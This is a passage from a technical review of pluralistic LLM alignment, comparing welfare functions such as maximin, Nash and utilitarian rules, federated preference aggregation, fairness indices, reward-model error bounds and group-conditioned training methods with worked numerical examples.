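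With that choice, MPO minimises the largest shortfall from a group's own best outcome, so it can select a different policy from maximin. Suppose one group could get at most 1 and another at most 0.5. A policy that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has a higher minimum than one that gives them 0.8 and 0.3, so maximin selects it. But its largest shortfall is 0.4, while the other policy leaves each group only 0.2 short. MPO therefore selects the other policy, even though the worse-off group gets less.

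Wang and colleagues tested MPO on three objectives: helpful, harmless and humorous answers. They trained one policy for each with DPO, starting from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare the results with the starting model. The figures are each method's lowest win rate across the three objectives, in percent:

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 |
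| Reward Soups (equal mixture of the three models) | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| Best single-objective policy | 44.4 | 47.6 |

MPO had the highest minimum at both settings, but at β = 0.1 it lost to the untrained starting model on helpfulness more often than it won. The MaxMin-RLHF baseline learned from three publicly available reward models, while MPO's policies learned from a dataset of human choices, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the objectives are combined. The objectives are qualities of an answer, not groups of people, and one person may want all three.

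Under maximin, the weight on the humorous policy fell to almost zero at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmless policy already earned a high humour reward, so the humorous policy had nothing to add. A group can likewise have no weight under maximin and still do well, if answers chosen for other groups suit it. The harmless policy did less well on humour with the GPT judges, winning 46.3% of comparisons against 56.5% for the humorous policy.

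### Aggregation when groups keep their data

In federated training, groups keep their preference data on their own machines and send only rewards to a central server, which combines them. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared four ways to do this: the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule of their own. They used survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with each country as a group, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

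The policy had to predict what "a typical group" would answer, either as a probability for each option or as a ranking. The prompt named no country, so the policy had to give one answer for all countries. This tests compromise better than the GR-IPO experiment, where the prompt named the country. For each country, a small separate model predicted the distribution of answers, and the reward measured how closely the policy's answer matched that prediction. A group's "utility" therefore measures how well the policy represents the group's opinions, which may differ from how satisfied its members would be with an assistant.

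The average in these experiments counts every country equally, whatever its population, so it is not the utilitarian rule. The difference matters because equal weights alone make the compromise win in the running example.

The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that the policy has served badly in the past. The server keeps a running score h_g of each group's rewards and sets

weight of group g = exp((1 − h_g) / 0.1) / (sum of the same expression over all groups)

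If two groups have running scores of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 12% and 88%. The server then multiplies each group's reward by its weight, exponentiates the products, averages the results, and takes the logarithm. If the groups' rewards are similar enough, it uses the plain average instead.

This formula resembles the family that Park and colleagues introduced, but its exponents are positive, which favours inequality. With equal weights of 0.5, rewards of 1 and 0 combine to 0.28, while rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 combine to 0.25. Any aversion to inequality must therefore come from the changing weights. With many groups, each weight is small and the formula is close to a weighted average, so it favours inequality less.

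The ranking experiment gave these results when training used a score that awards points for each option in its correct place, with more points for higher places:

| Rule | Fairness index | Average over countries | Worst country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
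| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best index and the best average, but the plain average had the best worst-country score. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but its table lists 0.61 as the rule's average over countries. The minimum rule had the lowest worst-country score of the four. It raises the lowest reward for each answer, and different countries may have the lowest reward on different questions, so it need not raise the score of the country that does worst overall.

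The adaptive rule switches to the plain average once the fairness index reaches 0.9. When the model predicted probabilities and Srewa and colleagues measured the match by cosine similarity, the index was already 0.97 before reinforcement learning began. The adaptive rule was therefore the same as the plain average in this setting, so their published scores agree.

### Adaptive weights in three models

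The 2026 follow-up, APPA, raised the threshold to 0.99 and smoothed the running scores, so that each new batch of rewards counts for a fifth. It covered three small models and a second dataset, OpinionQA, in which the groups are American demographic categories such as Protestants, men or people who earn over $100,000. In the ranking task, the scores for the worst-served group, followed by the average over groups, were:

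| Groups and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.359 / 0.469 | 0.420 / 0.475 | 0.461 / 0.511 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.417 / 0.526 | 0.431 / 0.451 | 0.487 / 0.536 |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.353 / 0.416 | 0.409 / 0.422 | 0.429 / 0.442 |
| US groups, Gemma | 0.309 / 0.518 | 0.312 / 0.500 | 0.315 / 0.503 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.270 / 0.475 | 0.294 / 0.434 | 0.285 / 0.499 |
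| US groups, Qwen | 0.210 / 0.424 | 0.237 / 0.428 | 0.230 / 0.450 |

For countries, adaptive weights gave the best result on both measures with every model. For the American groups, the minimum rule protected the worst-served group better with two of the three models. When the task was predicting probabilities, adaptive weights again did best for countries with all three models, but the minimum rule had a higher average for Qwen on the American groups (0.823 against 0.780). Srewa and colleagues attribute that exception to the model's small size.

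The headline improvement over the average rule, up to 28% for the worst-served group, comes from the first row, where the score rises from 0.359 to 0.461. In the 2025 experiment, which used the same survey and base model, the average rule scored 0.47 for the worst country and the adaptive rule 0.45. Between the two papers, the average rule's score fell by 0.11, while the adaptive rule's hardly changed. Other training settings also changed, and neither paper's tables include error bars, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

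Comparing the rules only with each other can also hide a loss relative to the original model. On the American groups, the Gemma model scored 0.318 for the worst-served group before reinforcement learning, slightly higher than after training with any of the three rules. On countries, the original Gemma model scored 0.434 for the worst-served country, higher than after training with the minimum rule.

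### A fairness index can rise while everyone loses

The fairness index in both federated papers measures how much the groups' rewards differ on each question:

index = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²), averaged over questions

The index equals 1 when every group has the same reward. Because the formula divides the spread by the mean, halving everyone's reward leaves the index unchanged. A policy that gives two groups rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 has an index of 0.96, while one that gives both groups 0.3 has an index of 1, even though both groups would prefer the first policy.

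In the APPA experiments, Srewa and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Llama on each question's most common answer. Gemma's index for ranking rose from 0.827 to 0.831, but its average score over countries fell from 0.461 to 0.339 and its worst-country score fell from 0.434 to 0.329. Llama's index fell from 0.846 to 0.824, while its average score rose from 0.363 to 0.461 and its worst-country score rose from 0.351 to 0.450. Anyone who chose by the index alone would have accepted the fine-tuning for Gemma and rejected it for Llama, ending up with lower average and worst-country scores in both cases.

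The index also penalises turn-taking. A policy that gives A on half the questions and B on the other half has an index of 0.5, because on each question one group gets 1 and the other gets 0, even though both groups average 0.5. A welfare function avoids the first problem because it never falls when every group gains. An evaluation that uses an index of dispersion should also report the average and the lowest group utility.

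### Whether a small group can dictate the policy

The maximin choice does not depend on group size. In the running example, it is C whether the minority makes up 20% of users or 1%. By the minimax theorem behind MPO, the maximin policy also maximizes some weighted average of the groups' utilities, and the weights measure how much influence the minority has. C has the highest weighted average when the minority's weight is between 40% and 60%. If the minority is 1% of users, each of its members therefore counts at least 66 times as much as a member of the majority.

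"Dictate" is still too strong a word here. If the minority could choose freely, it would choose B, which gives it 1 and the majority nothing. Under maximin, the minority has extra influence only while it is the worst-off group. If the policy gave B often, the majority would become the worst-off group, and training would favor the majority instead.

That reply fails in a harsher case. Suppose B is not available, the minority is 1% of users, and C is worth only 0.05 to each group. Maximin always gives C, so 99% of users lose 0.95 each so that the remaining 1% can gain 0.05 each. C is now also the minority's favourite response, so this is exactly the policy the minority would impose.

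Alpha-fairness with a finite α takes group size into account. At α = 2, the policy in the harsher case gives A 68% of the time, which yields utilities of 0.70 for the majority and 0.016 for the minority. Taking size into account also weakens the protection of small groups when a good compromise is available, as in the original example. A developer can instead maximise average utility subject to a welfare floor like the one Wojtowicz and colleagues tested, but applied to groups and set below the maximin value.

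Srewa and colleagues raise a different objection to maximin, which is that an update serving only the worst-off group discards what the policy could have learned from the other groups' rewards. Their adaptive weights give every group some influence. But these weights depend only on past rewards, so a group that makes up 1% of the population gets the same weight as one that makes up 50% if their past rewards are the same.

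Any rule that ignores size also depends heavily on who counts as a group. Suppose a group has an average utility of 0.6, but half of its members get 1 and the other half get 0.2. The group as a whole may never be the worst off, but if the developer splits it in two, the less satisfied half may determine the maximin policy, although nobody's preferences have changed. In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer makes this choice when setting the number of clusters, before anyone has compared the groups' utilities.

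## From predicted preferences to group outcomes: units, zero points and errors

The running example's table lists each group's utilities. A real developer has no such table and must infer the utilities from choices. Choices do not determine each group's unit or zero point, even if reward models predict every choice probability exactly. A reward model can also rank every pair of responses correctly and still lead to the wrong policy because it gets the size of a difference wrong.

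### What choices leave open

Suppose a member of group g prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(s_g · (u_g(y₁) − u_g(y₂)))

where u_g is the group's true utility and s_g measures how consistently its members choose the response that is better for them. At s_g = 0 they choose at random, and as s_g grows they almost always choose the better response. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this form with the same s for everyone. They write s as β, which has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.

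A reward model fitted to the group's choices recovers

r_g(y) = s_g · u_g(y) + b_g

for some constant b_g, which comparisons leave open. They leave the unit open too, because s_g and u_g appear only as a product, and even unlimited data cannot separate them. Ranking accuracy leaves still more open. Any change that keeps the responses in order, such as squaring positive utilities, leaves it at 100%.

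Whether this matters depends on the welfare function. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen classified welfare rules by the comparisons between people that they require, and he identified those comparisons by asking which changes to people's utility scales leave a rule's verdict the same. The same test works for groups:

| Welfare function | What it needs | Change that leaves the best policy the same |
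|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A common unit | Adding a different constant to each group's utilities |
| Nash | A meaningful zero for each group | Multiplying each group's utilities by a different positive number |
| Maximin | Comparable levels | Applying the same increasing function to every group's utility |
| Alpha-fair with any other finite α | A common unit and meaningful zeros | Multiplying all groups' utilities by the same positive number |

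Adding 0.5 to each of the minority's three utilities in the running example shifts their zero point without changing any choice probability. The utilitarian rule still picks A. Under maximin, the minority now seems better off than the majority when the policy gives C, so the best policy moves from always C to half A and half C. The minority's utility on the original scale then falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Under the Nash function, the best policy moves from half A and half C to always A, and the minority's utility on the original scale falls to 0.

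Somebody therefore has to choose a zero point. In John Nash's bargaining theory, it is what each party would get if they failed to agree. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare relative to a random choice between the two responses on offer. In the running example, a random choice among A, B and C gives each group a utility of 0.533. With that as the zero, the Nash policy chooses C 94% of the time and A the rest, which gives the groups utilities of 0.62 and 0.57 on the original scale. Setting the zero at each group's worst response instead gives them 0.80 and 0.30.

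A developer could settle part of this by asking people whether they would rather have C for certain or a gamble between their best and worst responses. The odds at which they are indifferent show where C lies between the two, without any assumption about noise. But the answers still don't place two groups on one scale.

### How noise becomes weight

Suppose the two groups in the running example are the same size. The utilitarian rule then picks C, whose average is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for A and B. Suppose also that the first group chooses with s = 1 and the second with s = 0.5, perhaps because its members work in a second language or under time pressure. The first group then picks A over B 73% of the time, and the second picks B over A 62% of the time.

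The two groups have equal stakes, but the second group's fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. Their zero point is correct. The estimated averages are 0.50 for A, 0.45 for C and 0.25 for B, so the policy always gives A, and the second group gets nothing because its members answered less consistently. For C to win, the second group must now make up 57% of the population, up from 40%.

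No one could detect the mistake from the choices, because halving a group's consistency changes its choices in the same way as halving its stakes. Accuracy parity and worst-group training wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because each reward model predicts its group's choices exactly.

Noise does not always cost a group influence. If the zeros are right, an alpha-fair function applied to fitted rewards gives group g a weight of

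w_g · s_g^(1−α)

instead of w_g. Halving a group's consistency halves its weight at α = 0, has no effect at α = 1, and doubles its weight at α = 2. Under maximin the noisy group looks poor, because all its fitted rewards are small. In the example the policy would then give B 37.5% of the time and C otherwise, which yields true utilities of 0.375 for the first group and 0.75 for the second.

Disagreement inside a group has a similar effect. Suppose three-quarters of a group's members gain 2 from the first of two responses and one quarter lose 2, and all of them choose with s = 1. The average gain is 1, but members choose the first response 69% of the time, which a Bradley-Terry model converts into a difference of only 0.80. A developer who compares this group with a unanimous one will underestimate the divided group's average gain by a fifth.

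One common remedy is to rescale every group's rewards so that the best response scores 1 and the worst 0. This would fix the error in the example, since each group's true utilities run from 0 to 1. But it would erase any real differences in stakes between groups. If one group's true utilities ran only from 0 to 0.1, rescaling would give each of its members ten times the weight they should have.

### A perfect ranking with the wrong sizes

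In this example, the shares are again the original 80% and 20%. The majority's reward model is exact, but the minority's scores C at 0.2 instead of 0.6. The minority's model still ranks B above C and C above A, so its ranking accuracy is 100%. Its average log-loss over the three pairs rises only from 0.635 to 0.648.

Always giving C now appears to leave the minority with 0.2. An even mix of A and B appears to give each group 0.5, which is correct because the estimates for A and B are exact. Under maximin, the developer therefore chooses the mix, and both groups get 0.5 instead of the 0.6 that C would have given them.

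Any estimate for C below 0.4 has this result. A smaller error does less damage. If the estimate is 0.5, the policy gives B 9% of the time and C otherwise, so the majority gets 0.55 and the minority 0.64. None of these errors changes the utilitarian rule's choice, because A leads C by 0.80 to 0.60 with the correct estimate and by more with a lower one.

### How much welfare errors can cost

These cases fit a general bound. Let Û_g(π) be the developer's estimate of group g's utility under policy π, and suppose it is never off by more than e_g:

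|Û_g(π) − U_g(π)| ≤ e_g for every available policy π

Take maximin first, and let E be the largest of the e_g. If no group's estimate is off by more than E, the lowest estimate cannot be more than E away from the lowest true utility. Write W for the true welfare of a policy and Ŵ for its estimated welfare, π_W for the policy that maximises W, and π̂ for the one that maximises Ŵ. Then

W(π̂) ≥ Ŵ(π̂) − E ≥ Ŵ(π_W) − E ≥ W(π_W) − 2E

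The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest estimated welfare. Maximin therefore loses at most twice the largest group error. The same steps work for the utilitarian rule with E equal to the share-weighted average error, Σ w_g · e_g, so the utilitarian rule loses at most twice that average.

The loss can be as large as twice the error. Suppose the worst-off group gets 0.6 from one response and 0.4 from another, and the developer underestimates the first by 0.1 and overestimates the second by 0.1. Both then appear to give 0.5, and if the developer chooses the second, the worst-off group gets 0.2 less than it could have. Often the loss is much smaller than the bound. In the perfect-ranking example, the minority's error is 0.4, so the bound is 0.8, but the actual loss is 0.1.

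Suppose the majority's error is 0.02 and the minority's is 0.3. The maximin bound is 0.60 whatever the groups' sizes. The utilitarian bound is 0.15 if the minority makes up 20% of users and 0.05 if it makes up 1%. This is the strongest case for worst-group methods, because under maximin the largest group error determines the guarantee, so reducing any other group's error does not improve it. Under the utilitarian rule, a developer gains more from improving predictions for large groups.

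A small utilitarian loss can include a large loss for a small group, because the utilitarian average weights each group by its share of users. If a group makes up 1% of users, a mistake that takes its utility from 1 to 0 lowers the average by only 0.01.

Zero-point errors also affect the bounds differently. If the developer gets only one group's zero point wrong, by 0.5, the utilitarian choice does not change. That part of the error can therefore be left out of e_g in the utilitarian bound, but it must be counted in full in the maximin bound.

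Random errors create a further problem for maximin, because the minimum of noisy estimates is too low on average even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two groups each have a true utility of 0.6, and each estimate comes out at 0.5 or 0.7 with equal chance. The lower estimate is 0.7 only when both come out high, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is 0.55. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.1, the minimum is too low by an average of 0.06 for two equally well-off groups and 0.15 for ten.

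This bias works against equal outcomes. Suppose the alternative to the policy that gives both groups 0.6 is one that gives them 0.8 and 0.57. With the same errors of plus or minus 0.1, the second policy's estimated minimum always comes from the group at 0.57 and averages 0.57. The unequal policy therefore looks better by 0.02 on average, although its worst-off group is worse off by 0.03. Picking the policy with the highest estimated minimum introduces an opposite bias, because a policy is more likely to be picked if its estimate happens to be too high. Estimating the chosen policy's group utilities again on fresh data removes the second bias but not the first.

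### Why test accuracy does not measure this error

Worst-group training limits the largest group log-loss, max_g L_g, but this does not guarantee the limit on the largest utility error that the maximin bound requires. Suppose members of a group choose one response 99% of the time and the reward model predicts 99.9%. The predicted reward difference is then too large by 2.3, but the log-loss is only 0.014 higher than if the model had predicted 99%.

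A larger problem is that the bound must hold for every policy the developer might choose, but a test set covers only the responses in it. Suppose the running example also includes a response F that is worth 0.9 to the majority and 0.1 to the minority, but the minority's reward model scores it at 0.9. A test set containing only A, B and C shows perfect accuracy for both groups. Maximin training selects F because it appears to give everyone 0.9, and the minority gets 0.1 instead of 0.6. Training searches for responses with high predicted reward, so it tends to find responses the reward model overrates.

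Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, tested how well accuracy predicts the result of training. A high-quality reward model stood in for human preferences, which let them calculate the true reward of any response. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between responses from the policy's own starting point (on-policy) and the others between responses from an existing dataset (off-policy). They built a sixth by taking the true reward and shrinking the differences between responses while keeping their order. All six had the same overall scale. They then used each to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Here are four of the six, with the true reward for comparison:

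| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the reward model that ranked outputs perfectly raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, the increase in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlation is partly due to their deliberate inclusion of a perfectly accurate model whose rewards barely vary.

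Reward variance here means how much scores differ among the responses the policy is likely to give. If they all score about the same, training changes the policy very slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, because training on an inaccurate reward model eventually stops raising the true reward and may lower it.

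How much accuracy matters also depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Only the ranking matters, so a reward model that ranks responses perfectly is always optimal. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a benchmark that tests a similar task, in which a reward model must usually find the one correct response among four. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well in tests with 17 reward models. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, provided that the reward model and the policy came from the same language model and were trained on similar prompts. When these conditions were not met, even reward models with top scores often failed to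 improve the policy.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the choice of prompts. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor of which reward model would give the better policy than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts, and it correlated negatively with policy performance. The corresponding check for groups would be to ask members of each group to compare responses from the current policy, and to repeat this as the policy changes. However, all three experiments use a single standard of quality, so none of them shows how well a reward model's accuracy for a group predicts that group's utility.

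### Fairness enforced on predictions

A developer can require equal or adequate outcomes for every group, but only in terms of predicted utility. If the developer requires the minority's predicted utility to be at least 0.5, and the prediction can be off by as much as 0.2, the minority's actual utility could be as low as 0.3.

*Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (Osei, 2026) measured this discrepancy in a simpler decision problem. A planner divides a budget among people in two groups to maximise total predicted benefit, while keeping the average predicted benefit per member equal across the groups. Suppose each group has one person, and the true benefits of full funding are 2 and 1, but the planner predicts 1.5 for both. The planner splits the budget evenly and expects a benefit of 0.75 for each person, but the true benefits are 1 and 0.5.

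In simulations, the true gap between groups was about zero when predictions were exact, 0.077 when the errors had a standard deviation of 2, and levelled off near 0.155 as the errors became very large. It levelled off because, when predictions are almost pure noise, equalising predicted benefit means funding roughly 30% of each group. Funding someone is worth 2.0 on average in one group and 1.4 in the other, so the gap cannot grow much beyond 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18.

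The average gap was about the same for 500 people as for 8,000, but it varied less between runs with 8,000. Osei concludes that more data does not correct the bias. But these simulations varied the number of people sharing the budget and held the size of the prediction errors fixed. More training data could still help by making the predictions more accurate.

Osei repeated the exercise with census records from California and Texas, using a model that predicted income and explained about 40% of its variation. The groups were White and Black respondents:

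| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| True gap without the constraint | $19,112 | $16,357 |
| True gap with equal predicted benefit | $6,577 | $5,846 |
| Share of the gap that remained | 34.4% | 35.7% |

In both states the constraint removed about two-thirds of the gap, and the remaining third could not be detected from the predictions alone. The "benefit" in this test is a person's income, not the effect of giving them anything, so the test demonstrates the mechanism but does not estimate how any real programme would perform. The constraint also requires parity between groups, which a welfare function does not, so the one-third figure has no direct counterpart for maximin or Nash.

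Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, attribute to Kleinberg, Rambachan and others the argument that a planner with a welfare function should train the predictor for accuracy alone and consider fairness only when choosing the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that this approach can fail when a bank learns whether people repay only by lending to them. If the bank has always refused a group whose members would have repaid, it has no data that would reveal the mistake, and a model fitted to its records can lead to decisions that are worse for both profit and fairness. They recommend including some randomness in the decisions so that every type of applicant remains in the data.

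Preference data can develop the same gap. If a deployed policy always gives A, users never react to B, and the developer learns nothing more about how much the minority values B. Comparisons collected specially for training avoid this, as long as they keep including responses that the current policy rarely gives.

### The cost of seeing only comparisons

The error bounds take the size of the errors as given. Researchers who study distortion instead examine how large the loss must be when a developer sees only comparisons. Gölz and colleagues define a training method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which fixes the unit and the zero point.

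If each user supplies a single comparison and nobody records what type of user they are, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

where s is again the consistency of choices. This is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.07 at s = 4 and 5.00 at s = 10. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because noise carries information about intensity. Someone who cares slightly and chooses with some noise picks the better response a little more than half the time, while someone who cares a great deal picks it nearly always. Without noise both pick it every time.

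The proof relies on different populations that produce the same pooled comparison data. Suppose that s = 5 and that 20% of users get utility 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others, while the remaining 80% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority nearly always picks the special response, and the majority picks it 38% of the time. Overall, every response wins half its comparisons. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for the others, but the pooled data do not reveal which response it is, though group labels would. If there are many responses, any method that uses only the pooled data will usually miss it and lose more than half the achievable average utility.

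Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a policy that no other policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Despite its name, it does not use the Nash welfare function. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of ordinary RLHF, by contrast, can grow exponentially with s when a limit on the KL divergence keeps the policy near its starting point.

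*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compared and the responses that the starting model tends to give. If the two distributions match and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to s, as the best method's does. Its summary for general readers adds that some loss is unavoidable when there is a mismatch, but that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. As with test accuracy, much depends on whether the data cover the responses that the policy will give.

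A policy can have low distortion and still leave a minority with nothing. In the running example, always giving A does this with a distortion of exactly 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing each group's utility with the most that a single mixture of responses could give that group. Given enough comparisons from each group, its algorithm trains a group-conditioned policy that meets Gölz and colleagues' bound for every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap. At s = 4, this guarantees each group about 48% of the most a single mixture could give it.

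This guarantee requires no common unit between groups, because it compares each group's utility only with what that group could have had. It does require a common unit within each group, because a group's utility is an average over its members. It also requires a fixed zero point, because distortion is a ratio. A group that gets 0.3 when it could have 0.6 has a distortion of 2, but adding 1 to all its utilities would reduce the distortion to 1.23. The analysis also assumes the same s for everyone.

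Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They also had a language model rate six answers to a question under different personas. These are the average distortions for the worst-off group, where lower is better:

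| Method | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every response | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, learning one policy for everyone served the worst-off group worse than not learning at all. It raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

The main tests used noise-free comparisons, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover, so their low distortions reflect these particular ratings. With noisy comparisons at s = 4, the groupwise algorithm had a distortion of 1.09 on the coffee data, and Nash learning had 1.27. Brodkey and colleagues call both studies exploratory, and they chose the coffee groups by judgement after some exposure to the data.

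## When equal accuracy does deliver equal outcomes

If the policy does not have to compromise between groups, better predictions for the worst-predicted group may be enough to satisfy that group. Compromise can be unnecessary when the policy can answer each group differently, when all groups want the same answers, or when the user receives the prediction itself.

### A policy that knows the user's group

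In GR-DPO, every prompt includes the name of the group, so the policy can learn a different answer for each one. Suppose a developer applies the maximin rule to such a policy:

maximise over π: (minimum over g of U_g(π) − β · KL_g(π ‖ π₀))

U_g is the predicted reward and KL_g is the drift from the starting model, both averaged over group g's prompts. Changing the answers to one group's prompts doesn't affect U_g − β · KL_g for any other group. The policy can therefore maximise this quantity separately for each group, which also maximises its minimum across groups. Ramesh and colleagues prove that each group's solution is the usual one, with π(y | x, g) proportional to π₀(y | x, g) · exp(r(x, g, y) / β). The utilitarian rule has the same solution. In the running example without a KL penalty, the majority gets A, the minority gets B, and each group's utility is 1.

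From this result they derive Proposition 2, which states that robustness at the policy step leads to the same GR-DPO loss as robustness at the reward step. The proof supports only the narrower claim that the maximin rule leaves the relation between rewards and the best policy unchanged. Substituting that relation into the worst-group reward loss gives GR-DPO, but substituting it into the ordinary reward loss gives ordinary DPO. The worst-group criterion therefore has to enter at the reward step, because adding it at the policy step doesn't change the loss.

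If the model is flexible enough to predict every group as well as possible, the same policy minimises both the average loss across groups and the largest group loss. Given enough data, ordinary DPO with group labels would then find each group's optimum without any fairness method.

Worst-group training may stop short of that optimum. Brodkey and colleagues point out that a group's loss can be below the largest group loss but still far above the lowest that group could reach. Suppose again that one group is nearly indifferent, so its loss cannot go below 0.688, and that 95% of a second group prefer one of two responses. A model that predicts 51% instead of 95% for the second group has a loss of 0.675 there, so improving that prediction would not lower the largest loss. With β = 1 and a starting model that gives both responses equally often, the policy would give the second group its preferred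 response 51% of the time instead of 95%.

The KL penalty can also keep outcomes unequal when every prediction is exact. Suppose the starting model gives both groups A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. With β = 1, the group-conditioned policy gives the majority a utility of 0.97 and the minority 0.17, because the starting model rarely gives the minority's favourite response. With β = 0.1, both groups get at least 0.99. Equal accuracy therefore leads to equal outcomes here only if the penalty is weak or the starting model favours neither group.

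### When the group label does not help

The argument assumes that the policy can represent each group's optimum. If the network's parameters cannot separate the groups, the label has little effect and the groups in practice share one policy. It then matters where the worst-group criterion is applied. In the running example with all utilities multiplied by 5, worst-group training of one pooled reward model led to a policy that gives C 68% of the time at β = 0.1. Maximin with exact reward models would give C 99% of the time, because the groups' average rewards put C ahead by 0.5 instead of 0.14.

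Often the developer does not know a user's group and has to guess. In the original example, suppose the policy gives A to users it classifies as majority members and B to the rest. Each group's utility is then the share of its members classified correctly. If that share is below 60% for both groups, both would be better off with C. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since a classifier that assigns everyone to the majority is right 80% of the time but gives the minority zero utility. A utilitarian developer who knows only the probability that a user belongs to the minority should give A when that probability is below 40%, B when it is above 60%, and the compromise, C, in between.

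Sometimes everyone must receive the same answer, as with a notice to all employees or a moderation rule for a forum. In these cases, knowing each reader's group does not remove the conflict, so the developer again needs a welfare function.

### Tests of group-conditioned policies

Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), handles groups that overlap. Someone may be both a parent and a coffee expert, and treating every combination of memberships as a separate group would split the data into up to 2^K parts for K groups. GLHF instead works as follows:

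1. Keep a mixture of responses and a weight for each group.
2. When a user arrives, take a weighted average of the mixtures for all of that user's groups.
3. Draw one response from this average and another at random from the rest, and record which one the user prefers.
4. In each of the user's groups, shift the mixture towards the winning response, within a KL limit.
5. Raise a group's weight if its mixture favoured the winner over the loser more strongly than the average did, and lower it if the reverse was true.

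The final policy averages the policies from all rounds. With enough comparisons, no single mixture of responses would beat it head-to-head by much in any listed group. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, so a group with 5% of users needs four times as many comparisons in total as one with 20%. The number of groups has only a logarithmic effect.

In the coffee test, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.25 under the same algorithm without group information. For the synthetic ratings, the figures were 1.07 and 1.35. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing the groups. Choosing pairs according to the current policy, instead of uniformly at random, lowered distortion by only 0.01 to 0.03.

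For coffee, the gain over Nash learning was 0.20 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.25). Under the KL limit, the policy could give any one coffee at most about 73% of the time, and the benchmark had the same limit. When simulated choices were very noisy, the version with random pairs did slightly worse for the worst-off coffee group than picking a coffee uniformly at random. Distortion is relative to what each group could have had, so a group that dislikes all four coffees can have a distortion of 1 and still be dissatisfied.

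Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change the reinforcement-learning step instead. In ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization, the "group" is a batch of responses to one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The personalised version, P-GRPO, uses the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for the user's preference cluster:

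advantage = (R − μ_cluster) / σ_cluster

Training reinforces responses with a positive advantage. Suppose a cluster's rewards average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and every response in a batch scores 0.4. Ordinary normalisation gives each response an advantage of 0, while P-GRPO gives each an advantage of 1. But adding the same constant to the advantage of every response to a prompt has no effect on average, so much of the lasting difference probably comes from dividing by the cluster's standard deviation instead of the batch's.

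Wang and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens, a dataset of about 6,000 users' film histories. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to pick the film each user watched next from a short list, and a clustering algorithm grouped users by profile. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served clusters:

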